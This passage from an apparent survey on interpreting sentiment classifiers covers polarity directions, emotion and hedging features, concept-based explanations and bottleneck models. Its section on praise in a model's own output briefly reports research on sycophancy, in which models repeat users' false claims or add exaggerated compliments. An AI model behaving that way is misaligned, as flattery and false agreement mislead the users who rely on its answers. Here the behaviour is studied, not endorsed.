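These two results are compatible. Suppose each difference is a step of length 1 along the polarity direction plus a step of length 2 in a perpendicular direction that varies independently from pair to pair. The polarity direction then accounts for $1/(1+4)=20\%$ of the squared length. Averaging over 132 pairs shrinks the perpendicular part to a length of about $2/\sqrt{132}\approx 0.17$, so the average has a cosine similarity of about 0.98 with the polarity direction. A large remainder is therefore not evidence of hidden structure, since it could also result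 from noise.

To test for structure directly, Du and colleagues removed the shared direction from each difference and checked whether the remainder was closest to the average for its own tone. The match rate exceeded the 95th percentile for shuffled labels by 11 to 36 percentage points, depending on the model and on how they combined each text's activations. The margin for audience was 5 to 33 points. On Llama, they also steered with the tone components left after removing polarity. The steered texts won 92.8% of blind comparisons for the target tone, and 98.7% of them kept the requested polarity.

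A model represents the contrast between good and bad news partly differently in casual text than in formal text. Tone and audience are not phrase categories, but the experimental design would work well for categories like praise or hedging. One could hold the event and the polarity constant and vary only whether the writer hedges.

### Fine-tuning BERT

The models above learned to predict text and had no sentiment labels. In *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, Nadipalli (2025) studied what changes when a model is trained to classify. He compared BERT before and after fine-tuning (further training on labeled examples) on IMDB reviews, Spotify app reviews and news headlines. On IMDB, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 54% to 93%.

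Nadipalli trained SAEs with 1,024 features on three of BERT's twelve layers, selected the three features with the most variable activations in each layer, and plotted those activations on test sentences. The table shows the results for IMDB.

| Layer | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Mostly prepositions, articles and other general words | "Cast", "plot" and "director", with some influence of polarity |
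| 6 | General words and words like "love" and "hate" | General and movie-related words, punctuation, and more activation on negative words |
| 12 | Similar activation on most sentences | Strong contrast between positive and negative sentences |

In layer 12 of the fine-tuned model, activations were strong on a sentence calling the plot predictable and the acting terrible, and weak on one calling the plot unpredictable and the acting brilliant. A detector for negative polarity would produce this pattern, but so would a detector for the word "terrible". Nadipalli judged the activation plots by eye, without intervening on the features or scoring their match to linguistic categories. Choosing features by variance also favours polarity, since little else would separate reviews so sharply in a model trained to predict polarity.

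Nadipalli also compared the average activations before and after fine-tuning, which doesn't require naming features. The cosine similarity was near 1 in the early layers and dropped markedly in the last few. The drop was largest for news topics and more gradual for the two sets of reviews. Fine-tuning for sentiment therefore seems to mainly change the late layers. If so, categories that don't help predict the label, such as hedging, may be easier to find in earlier layers, but Nadipalli did not test this.

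### Negation and intensifiers

A sentiment model has to handle words like "not" and "very", but it doesn't necessarily have a dedicated detector for each. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* cites a 2016 study that found "intensification neurons", which activate for words that strengthen a sentiment. The study examined a sentiment classifier that predates transformers.

The 2023 study of polarity gives a few examples of transformer neurons, in GPT-2 small, whose output points unusually strongly along or against the polarity direction. Besides the neurons for "however" and for negative words after a contracted "not", one activates on "hesitate" after a negation and another on "but" after "not bad".

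They traced the "not hesitate" neuron back through the network by comparing "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate". Part of the difference in the neuron's activation comes from an early-layer component that copies information from "not" to the next word, and part comes from a neuron that activates on "don't", "not" and "no". GPT-2 small therefore appears to have at least one general detector for negation words, along with several for specific combinations of a negation and what it negates.

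Linguists would recognise most of these constructions, and the neurons' outputs suggest how the model could use them to update polarity, but the evidence is only a handful of examples. The researchers chose the neurons for their output and named them from top activating texts. They did not measure precision or recall, or ablate individual neurons. The name "not hesitate" also doesn't specify what the neuron contributes to a prediction, since the phrase can appear in both praise ("would not hesitate to recommend") and complaints ("would not hesitate to sue").

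### Emotions

Emotion categories are finer than polarity. Anger, fear, sadness and disgust, for example, are all negative. In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) studied how language models tell emotions apart. They collected 9,870 texts whose writers had labeled their own emotions, and asked seven Gemma and Llama models to classify each text as anger, joy, sadness, fear, surprise or disgust.

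For each emotion, they started with the sparse features that were most active on texts with that label, at the last position of the prompt. They set each feature to zero and measured how much the model's scores for the six emotions changed. If $w_e$ is the change in the score for emotion $e$, then

$$p_e=\frac{|w_e|}{\sum_{e'}|w_{e'}|}$$

is that emotion's share of the feature's total effect. A feature that affects only anger has a share of 1 for anger and 0 for everything else, while a general feature has about one sixth for each. Shu and colleagues kept the features whose effect was concentrated on few emotions, and then the smallest group of them that produced nearly the full effect. This left an average of 251 features per model, or about 3.3 per layer for each emotion.

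Fear depended on a few features with strong effects, while disgust depended on more features with weaker effects. The feature groups for disgust and anger overlapped more than those for any other pair of emotions, with an intersection over union of 0.12, and their average activations correlated at 0.48 across texts. In some models, the disgust features fell into subgroups, one for physical contamination and another for offences against social norms.

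When Shu and colleagues ablated an emotion's features in a single layer of Gemma 2 9B, the share of originally correct predictions that changed rose from less than 20% for the earliest features to around 80% in the final layers. Fear was the easiest emotion to remove this way and disgust the hardest. They also copied the activations of these features from texts about one emotion into the model's processing of texts about another. Copying fear features often made the model answer "fear", but copying disgust features often made it answer "anger".

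These effects are large compared with those of Khan and colleagues, who lowered accuracy on polarity by at most a few points when they removed emotion directions. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ, and a model can depend on its fear features to answer "fear" without needing them to recognise a bad review. Shu and colleagues also selected features for their effect on the answer, which partly explains why their effects are large.

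Another doubt is that they measured the features at the end of a prompt that asks for an emotion, where late layers are predicting the next word. A feature active there could represent the answer "fear" rather than the frightening part of the text. The larger effects in later layers fit that explanation. Measuring the features on the words that describe the frightening event, with no question after them, would help to decide between the two interpretations.

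Vocabulary is a less likely explanation. Shu and colleagues trained one multiplier per feature, 251 per model on average, to improve accuracy, and the average F1 over the six emotions rose from 0.60 to 0.70. They then removed texts containing words and word pairs that strongly predict a label, balanced the labels, and applied the same multipliers without retraining. F1 rose by about as much as before, from 0.54 to 0.65. The researchers acknowledge that some of the confusion between anger and disgust may also come from the labels, since a person who reports disgust may be angry too.

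In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) took up to ten words that people associate with each of 26 emotions in English and Chinese, and collected every sparse feature that any of these words activated in a Gemma or Llama model. They then compared the features' activations on thousands of words with human ratings of valence (how pleasant a word is) and arousal (how intense it is).

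Wu and colleagues reduced the activations to three dimensions, which correlated significantly with both ratings in both languages. However, they used the emotion labels to produce these dimensions, and the labels already contain much of the information about valence. They also report that the features predict people's ratings of individual words and can steer the emotion of generated text.

This makes valence and arousal readable from the features, but it is poor evidence for specialised detectors. The 8,249 English emotion features in Gemma are about half of all the features in that SAE, and a set that large must include many for things other than emotion. Most of the comparison also used single words, so it doesn't show how the features respond to phrases like "not happy".

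### Praise in a model's own output

Most of the recent work on praise in language models is about flattery. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes two behaviours that people often call sycophancy. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim even though it gives the right answer when asked neutrally. In sycophantic praise, it adds exaggerated compliments such as "You are fantastic", whether or not the user is right. The paper argues that the two have separate causes inside the model, so one can change without the other.

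*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) also treats the behaviours as separable and notes that most of the praise it studied was for the user's work or results. A model can therefore overpraise a user's essay without changing its position on anything.

Neither definition matches praise in a review, where the writer praises a product and the model has to recognise it. A detector for sycophantic praise has to be active when the model is about to compliment the user, possibly before it has written any favourable words. It may be inactive when the model reads "the best phone of the year", because that sentence isn't about the user and the model didn't write it.

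Agreement is also the wrong comparison here, because praise could be separate from agreement without being separate from positive polarity or from a small set of words like "fantastic". *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* doesn't distinguish deserved praise from flattery either. That makes sense for studying compliments, but it means that its praise category depends mainly on wording.

Radford's sentiment unit both detects polarity in text the model reads and controls it in text the model writes. To test whether a single direction can do both for praise, researchers could take one that makes a model flatter its users, project reviews onto it, and check whether it separates praise from other positive phrases. If it did, and ablating it changed the model's predictions for the praise, the direction would be a candidate praise detector for a sentiment model.

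### Hedged wording and uncertainty

Work on hedging in language models covers three things. Sentiment analysis needs the first, which is hedging by a reviewer, as in "the battery might be a problem". The second is hedging by a model in its own answer, as in "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1912". The third is uncertainty in the model itself, meaning that it would give different answers if asked the same question repeatedly, even if each answer sounds confident.

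Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, report that a single direction in a model's activations controls how uncertain its answers sound. How uncertain the answers sounded correlated only moderately with how much they varied in meaning. The mismatch between the two predicted false answers better than the variation in meaning alone. Adjusting the direction reduced confident false answers to short questions by about 30% on average, relative to the original rate.

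That is good evidence that the models use the direction to word their answers. But a direction that makes an answer sound doubtful isn't a reliable measure of whether the model has grounds for doubt, and these results don't show how the direction responds when someone else writes "might".

The third kind of uncertainty is the subject of Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*. They worked with three models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and built directions from lists of words that express doubt or certainty. For each word, they used an existing method to estimate which change in a middle layer would make the model more likely to produce that word later. They averaged these directions over the doubt words and over the certainty words, scaled both averages to length 1, and subtracted:

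$$b_c=\frac{\mu_c^{+}-\mu_c^{-}}{\lVert \mu_c^{+}-\mu_c^{-}\rVert}.$$

Here $\mu_c^{+}$ is the average for doubt, $\mu_c^{-}$ is the average for certainty, and $c$ is one of four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. The researchers then made the four directions perpendicular to one another.

To test the directions, they used them to compute an uncertainty score at the end of the model's reasoning and checked whether it was higher for wrong answers. They compared answers of similar length, because wrong answers tend to be longer. When one wrong and one right answer were picked at random, the wrong one had the higher score 66% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. A standard measure based on next-word probabilities gave 63% to 69%, and did better than the directions on one of the three models. Multiplying the two gave 68%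 to 71%, higher than any other method in the comparison. The directions therefore contain some information about errors that the word probabilities lack.

Braun and colleagues also added the directions to the model's activations on simple questions, and in the examples they show, its answers became hesitant. The model can evidently use these directions when it writes.

The labels for individual words are harder to trust because the method scales the four projections to a fixed overall length before reporting each one's share. Even a word with almost no uncertainty gets shares that add up to 100%. In one example, a model answers a question about Hamlet, and the method assigns the word "play" to ambiguity, though there may have been almost no uncertainty to classify.

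*U-Space* takes its directions from words like those reviewers use to hedge, so the directions might also detect hedges in reviews. They would need testing on pairs such as "the battery seems to die by noon" and "the battery dies by noon", because a reviewer's hedge doesn't have to make the model uncertain about anything, even about whether the reviewer is unsure.

Question ambiguity is related to hedging. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise questions that leave out necessary information, such as a time or a place. The probes were between 90.7% and 97.1% accurate for three models on two datasets. For each model, the probes for the two datasets shared at least one of the five coordinates with the largest weights. Zhang and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, although they belong to the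 layer's output vector and not to its feed-forward part.

They report that steering a few of these coordinates makes the models decline to answer. But a question can be ambiguous without containing a hedge, and "might be the best phone of the year" is hedged but not ambiguous. The probe could also depend on vocabulary, since clear questions are more likely to include a date or place name.

The only evidence on hedges in the input comes from older models and concerns individual words. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues found BERT neurons that track "can" and "would", but did not test whether these neurons affect a prediction.

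### Complaint

None of these researchers tested for complaints separately from negative sentiment, though some of their material contains complaints. When Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment unit at −1, one of the resulting reviews described a breached expectation, mentioning that the product was bought in the hope that it would help and ending "Very disappointed". But the same setting produced negative reviews of every kind, so the result shows only that complaints occur with negative sentiment.

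Anger features would probably detect complaints poorly, even though many customers who complain are angry. They would likely miss the polite complaint about the missing necklace and activate on "You suck". A detector that activated on both would be tracking negative sentiment or anger, depending on which example activated it more.

Researchers could test for complaints by adapting the paired texts of Du and colleagues. The bad outcomes in those texts include a restaurant that gives customers a confusing message and makes them wait, which many annotators would call a complaint, but the matching good outcome also differs in polarity. A better pair would keep the bad outcome and change only what the writer had expected, for example "the battery lasts four hours, as the box says" and "the battery lasts four hours, not ten as the box says". A complaint detector should be active only on the second.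 The second is also likely to be more negative, so researchers would still have to control for the strength of the polarity when they score the match and when they ablate the detector.

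## Explaining a prediction by groups of detectors

A review can activate dozens of detectors at once, and few readers would learn much from a list of them all. Adding up the detectors' effects by category gives a shorter explanation. A *concept family* is a phrase category, such as praise, together with the detectors that match it. The explanation has one total for each family and one for the detectors that belong to none.

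### Adding up the contributions

The calculation is simplest in a one-layer CNN, where filter $j$ adds $c_j=p_j\,(W_{+j}-W_{-j})$ to the positive label's lead. A family's contribution is the sum of $c_j$ over its filters. The lead $s$ is the sum over all filters, and the probability of "positive" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. (Some networks also add a constant to each label's score, and the difference between the constants then needs its own line.)

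Suppose six filters are active on the review "Great screen, very happy with the camera, but the battery might be a problem", with these invented values:

| Best n-gram | Activation | Weight difference | Contribution | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great screen , | 3.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 | praise |
| very happy with | 2.0 | +0.3 | +0.6 | praise |
| be a problem | 2.8 | −0.5 | −1.4 | complaint |
| might be a | 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | hedging |
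| with the camera | 2.0 | +0.4 | +0.8 | none |
| , but the | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 | none |

Praise contributes +2.1, complaint −1.4, hedging −0.2 and the unassigned filters +0.6. These add up to a score of 1.1, which gives a positive label a probability of 0.75. Setting the praise filters to zero lowers the score to −1.0 and the probability to 0.27, so the positive label depends on those filters.

The unassigned filters contribute a net 0.6 out of a total absolute contribution of 4.3, or 14%. They partly cancel, because one adds 0.8 and the other subtracts 0.2. If each filter is counted separately, the unassigned share is 1.0 out of 4.7, or 21%. Without the unassigned filters, the probability would be 0.62 and the label would still be positive. If the label had changed, the named categories would not have been enough to explain the prediction.

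The hedging line shows that removing the hedge filter's contribution raises the probability of "positive" to 0.79, because the filter has a fixed weight and so pushes every review in the same direction. But a person would probably find the review more negative without "might", which softens the complaint. The explanation describes the network correctly, and it shows that the network handles this hedge badly.

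Setting a filter to zero also differs from deleting words. If the reviewer had left out "great screen", the filter would have returned the score of its next-best n-gram, which might be well above zero. The effects add up only when measured as scores. Removing each family in turn changes the probability by amounts that sum to 0.40, although the whole review raises it by only 0.25, from 0.50 to 0.75.

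Whoever builds the explanation should assign filters to families before reading the review. Otherwise, they could easily label a filter "praise" just because the review is positive.

### When the sum is only approximate

The sum is exact in this network because only the softmax follows the weighted sum. If a nonlinear layer comes between the detectors and the output, one detector's effect can depend on the others. Suppose a later unit computes $\max(0,a-b)$, where praise gives $a=3$ and complaint gives $b=2$. The unit's value is 1. Removing praise lowers it by 1, and removing complaint raises it by 2. Measured this way, the contributions are +1 and −2, which sum to −1 instead of 1.

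One solution is to add the families in every possible order and average each family's effect. If praise comes first, it adds 3 and complaint then subtracts 2. If complaint comes first, it changes nothing and praise then adds 1. The averages are +2 for praise and −1 for complaint, which sum to the total effect of 1. These averages are called Shapley values, after a method from game theory for dividing a shared payoff. They always sum to the total effect, but they rely on combinations of activations that real text may never have produced in the model.

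Sparse features add a complication, because a sparse autoencoder does not reconstruct activations perfectly. If a classifier reads a layer's activations $h$ directly, with weight difference $w$, then in the earlier notation for an SAE

$$w\cdot h=\sum_j z_j\,(w\cdot \mathbf{d}_j)+w\cdot b_d+w\cdot(h-\hat h).$$

The last term is the part of the score that the SAE missed. It belongs to no family, so it should be counted as unassigned, however large it is. The equation no longer holds if the model rescales $h$ before classifying or if more layers follow. In that case one can ablate the whole family, run the rest of the model, and show the actual change next to the estimate. Readers can then see if, for example, the estimate for praise is 2.1 but the score falls by only 0.9.

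### A detector that fits two families

Jacovi and colleagues' Yelp filter had two groups of n-grams, with 83% in one and 17% in the other. If these were different phrase categories, dividing the filter's contribution 83 to 17 in every review would assign most of it to the wrong category when a review contained only the rarer kind of phrase. In a CNN, the filter's maximum comes from a single n-gram, so an annotator can instead apply the written rules to that n-gram and assign the whole contribution to its category. If the n-gram is hedged praise, the contribution can go on a separate line for phrases that fit both categories.

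A transformer's detector may not depend on any one phrase, so it is more accurate to give a group's contribution as a range. Suppose the detector behind the +0.6 in the example may or may not belong to the praise group. Praise then contributes between 1.5 and 2.1, and removing it leaves a probability between 0.27 and 0.40. The label changes either way, so the uncertainty about this detector does not matter here.

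### Switching off detectors by hand

Explanations of this kind assume that people can tell what a detector responds to. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested this by asking crowd workers to judge the 30 filters of a CNN from word clouds, and then switching some filters off. To switch a filter off, they multiplied its output weights by zero and retrained the output layer, leaving the filters unchanged.

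In the Yelp experiment, each filter got a score from −2 to 2 depending on how well the workers' answers matched the label it supported. The researchers divided the filters by score into three groups of ten and tested the network without each group in turn. Its F1, averaged over the two labels, was 0.732 with all filters, 0.676 without the top group, 0.710 without the middle group and 0.743 without the bottom group. One would expect this order if the workers' judgements were good. The small gain from removing the bottom group could be chance, because the results are averages over three networks whose scores differed by more than that gain.

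The same procedure failed for recurrent networks, where removing the middle group did more harm than removing the top one. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that their word clouds for these networks did not accurately show what the features did.

In other experiments, they switched off a filter when most workers did not choose the label it supported. For a network that classified texts as Christian or atheist, this removed about 14 of the 30 filters. F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroup posts it was trained for and rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion. Many of the network's typical words for atheism had been names of people who posted in the newsgroup. For sentiment, the researchers trained on clothing reviews and removed six filters, including the one for "my … year old". F1 on clothing fell from 0.862 to 0.856, and F1 for negative music reviews rose from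 0.640 to 0.668.

The method had mixed results with gender bias. One network classified biographies as describing either a surgeon or a nurse. The researchers measured how far the error rates for biographies of men and of women were from the overall rate. Switching off about 11 filters reduced this gap from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives, while F1 fell by less than two points.

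On a dataset of abusive posts, however, the workers' choices increased the false-positive gap from 0.232 to 0.303. Many of the remaining filters responded to n-grams such as "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women. The workers had reason to keep these filters, since the network was supposed to detect abuse. When one annotator instead removed every filter that involved gender words, 18 on average, the gap fell to 0.205, but F1 dropped from 0.783 to 0.743. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues list as a limitation that a filter that detects two things can't be disabled for only one of them.

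People can therefore judge many CNN filters well enough to improve a network on new kinds of text. The experiments did not test whether the word clouds helped anyone understand a particular prediction. The bias and new-text experiments also lacked a comparison with switching off the same number of filters at random.

### Looking for features behind errors

A sparse autoencoder has too many features to inspect them all. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, present SAEfarer, a tool that ranks the features by their connection to a classifier's predictions and errors. The user chooses a predicted label and a true label, and the tool calculates how often that combination occurs among the texts that activate each feature. For example, if a feature is active on 40 news articles and the model mislabels 10 of them as business when they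 are about science, the feature scores 25% for that error.

In a sentiment model, the same ranking could show whether errors are common where a hedging feature is active but, as Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge, not whether the feature causes them. The ranking also treats weak and strong activations alike. One of their features responds most strongly to nuclear weapons and more weakly to international conflict in general. Rare features need care because a feature with two errors in four articles would rank above one with 400 errors in 1,000.

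Five PhD students who work on interpretability tried the tool on a BERT model for news topics, using an SAE with 6,144 features. After a tutorial and some practice, each had 30 minutes to explore the model. They gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100, which counts as "good" on the standard scale. Most wanted to see all the features active on a given text, and one wanted to see groups of features that activate together and accompany particular predictions or errors. An explanation by groups of detectors would provide both. Some participants complained that many features made no sense or behaved differently on text they typed in. The study did not measure whether the students understood the model better afterwards, and it did not compare the tool with any other.

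### Can people predict the model's answer?

A more demanding test of an explanation is whether people can use it to predict what the model will do. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, ran such a test with 24 online participants, 20 beer reviews and 20 news texts. Their model, ECO-Concept, learns 20 concepts during training and scores the words of a text for each one. Each concept's total score goes into a linear output layer, so the contributions add up exactly, as in the CNN. A language model describes each concept and marks the words that fit the description. Further training brings the concept's scores closer to those marks.

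Participants first classified the texts without help. They then saw an explanation from one of four methods, showing how much each concept contributed to the labels, and predicted the model's answer. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Beer: correct | Beer: confidence | News: correct | News: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| ConceptSHAP | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
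| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

All four kinds of explanation helped, and ECO-Concept did best on both tasks. The differences between methods are less certain because there were only 60 answers per method and task, with three people answering each question. On beer reviews, ECO-Concept beat Cockatiel by a single answer. With ECO-Concept's explanations, participants were right far more often about beer reviews than before, but felt slightly less confident.

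Sun and colleagues chose texts on which the models were right 80% to 90% of the time. They don't say whether they scored the unaided answers against the model's output. If they did, even someone who classified every text correctly would have scored only 80% to 90%. An explanation can raise that score by showing people where the model is wrong, which is useful in practice.

But the test may measure arithmetic more than understanding. Anyone who adds +2.1, −1.4, −0.2 and +0.6 can tell that the model will predict "positive", even without knowing what the four lines mean. It would be harder to predict what the model does after the praise is removed, or how it classifies a new review without an explanation. Participants also saw each text a second time with the explanation, so rereading could account for some of the gain.

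In *Linearly-interpretable concept embedding models for text analysis*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people seven questions about explanations of restaurant reviews. Some questions let participants choose a list of weighted concepts, a logical rule from a competing method, or neither. Nearly 80% of the machine-learning experts preferred the weighted concepts, as did most of the other participants. People can find an explanation plausible even if it misdescribes the model, so these preferences are weak evidence of accuracy. In the other questions, participants inferred the model's answer from the weighted concepts. Both groups did well, but the researchers don't report how well people did without an explanation.

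### Building the categories into the model

One can build a model that has to use named categories, instead of searching a finished model for praise and complaint detectors. Such a model is called a *concept bottleneck* model because its output layer receives only the values of the named concepts.

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Classification with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, by Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, describes text bottleneck models, which classify text using concepts that a language model proposes and scores. GPT-4 looks at examples that the current version misclassifies and proposes a concept that would help tell them apart, along with a question and a list of allowed answers. It then answers the question for each text, usually with a score of +1, 0 or −1. A linear layer learns a weight for each concept, and the system keeps the concept only if the predictions improve.

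One of their illustrations is a review of a Mother's Day brunch. The scores and weights for five of the concepts are as follows.

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer recommendation | +1 | 0.454 | +0.454 |
| Value for money | −1 | 0.193 | −0.193 |
| Atmosphere | −1 | 0.165 | −0.165 |
| Restaurant variety | +1 | 0.088 | +0.088 |
| Food quality | 0 | 0.275 | 0 |

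The contributions add up exactly, with no part left unassigned. But some of the scores look wrong, because the review doesn't mention prices and says that everyone was happy with the food. GPT-4 also has to quote snippets of the review to support its answers, such as "food for everyone" for restaurant variety, so a reader can check whether the evidence fits the score. But the snippets don't show how GPT-4 arrived at its answer, and Sun and colleagues object that the step from text to concepts remains largely a black box.

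Ludan and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers matched those of crowd workers 82% of the time on average for restaurant reviews, but only 57% for fake news. The fake-news concepts included "fact checking", which GPT-4 could not do without outside sources.

### What the bottleneck costs

Text bottleneck models did about as well as ordinary models on some sentiment tasks but worse on news. The table gives accuracy in percent.

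| Task | Text bottleneck | GPT-4 with up to ten examples | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 92.4 | 91.2 | 91.6 | 78.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 97.6 | 98.0 | 96.4 | 87.2 |
| Sentiment of poems | 79.6 | 62.8 | 82.0 | 71.2 |
| News topics | 83.2 | 90.8 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Fake news | 77.6 | 84.2 | 95.0 | 70.5 |

These tests are small, with about 250 texts per task, so the bottleneck's lead over GPT-3.5 on movie reviews amounts to two reviews. In predicting star ratings for restaurants, the bottleneck had a higher mean squared error than GPT-4 (0.431 versus 0.272). The method is also expensive, because it requires a separate GPT-4 query for every concept and text.

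A bottleneck with only a few categories can lose much more accuracy. De Santis and colleagues classified restaurant reviews with a linear output layer that used four concepts, such as good food and good service. It reached 71.4% accuracy, though this varied widely between runs, while an ordinary classifier on the same text encodings reached 88.8%. Using a language model's yes-or-no answers as the concept values raised the bottleneck's accuracy to 82.7%.

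Part of this loss is unavoidable. If we describe a review only by whether praise, complaint and hedging are each present, there are eight possible descriptions. "Nice screen, but the speakers crackle" and "nice screen, but the battery caught fire" get the same description and therefore the same label.

ECO-Concept avoids the loss by learning its concepts from the task. It scored 93.7% on IMDB reviews, the same as an ordinary RoBERTa model, a successor to BERT. But only 13 of its 20 concepts for IMDB (65%) had a clear meaning. The other seven contribute to predictions but have no usable name, like the unassigned filters in the phone review.

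De Santis and colleagues keep the named concepts but use a neural network to set new weights for each text. In their example, a drug reviewer mentions side effects but adds that most other medications cause them too, and the model gives side effects little weight. This version reached 89.9% on restaurant reviews. The explanation shows how much each concept counted in a text, but not why the network gave it that weight.

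### Concepts that smuggle in the label

A bottleneck explains nothing if one of its concepts just restates the label. Three members of Ludan's team judged the concepts for six datasets and found that 15% leaked the label, while 25% repeated another concept. Leaks were most common for the sentiment of poems, where they affected about half of the 15 concepts. Examples of leaks include "expressed negativity" for poems and "overall experience" for restaurant reviews. Wang and colleagues meant to exclude such concepts by requiring that a feature not restate the label.

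A concept with a proper name can also leak. GPT-4 reads the whole review before it scores "value for money", so it might answer −1 because the review sounds unhappy. One could check for this by having it score reviews that praise the price and complain about everything else. Polarity can also leak through the weights when they are chosen separately for each review. If at least one concept is present, a network that has recognised the polarity could set the weights to produce any label. De Santis and colleagues report that changing the concept values strongly affects their model's predictions. This suggests that the model relies on the concepts, but the weights could still carry polarity too.

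### What a bottleneck says about another model

If a bottleneck gives praise a large weight, then the bottleneck uses praise, but a CNN or BERT model trained on the same reviews may not, even if the two make the same predictions. The other model could rely on names, or on "my … year old".

One could train the bottleneck to copy the other model's predictions instead of the correct labels, as the classifier in ClassifSAE does with sparse features. High agreement would then show that praise and complaint are enough to predict the other model's output on ordinary reviews, but not that the other model uses them. To test whether it does, one can edit the reviews, for example by removing only the praise, and compare how much each model's score changes. If the bottleneck's score falls by 2.1 and the other model's barely changes, the explanation does not apply to the other model, no matter how often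 the two agreed before the edit.
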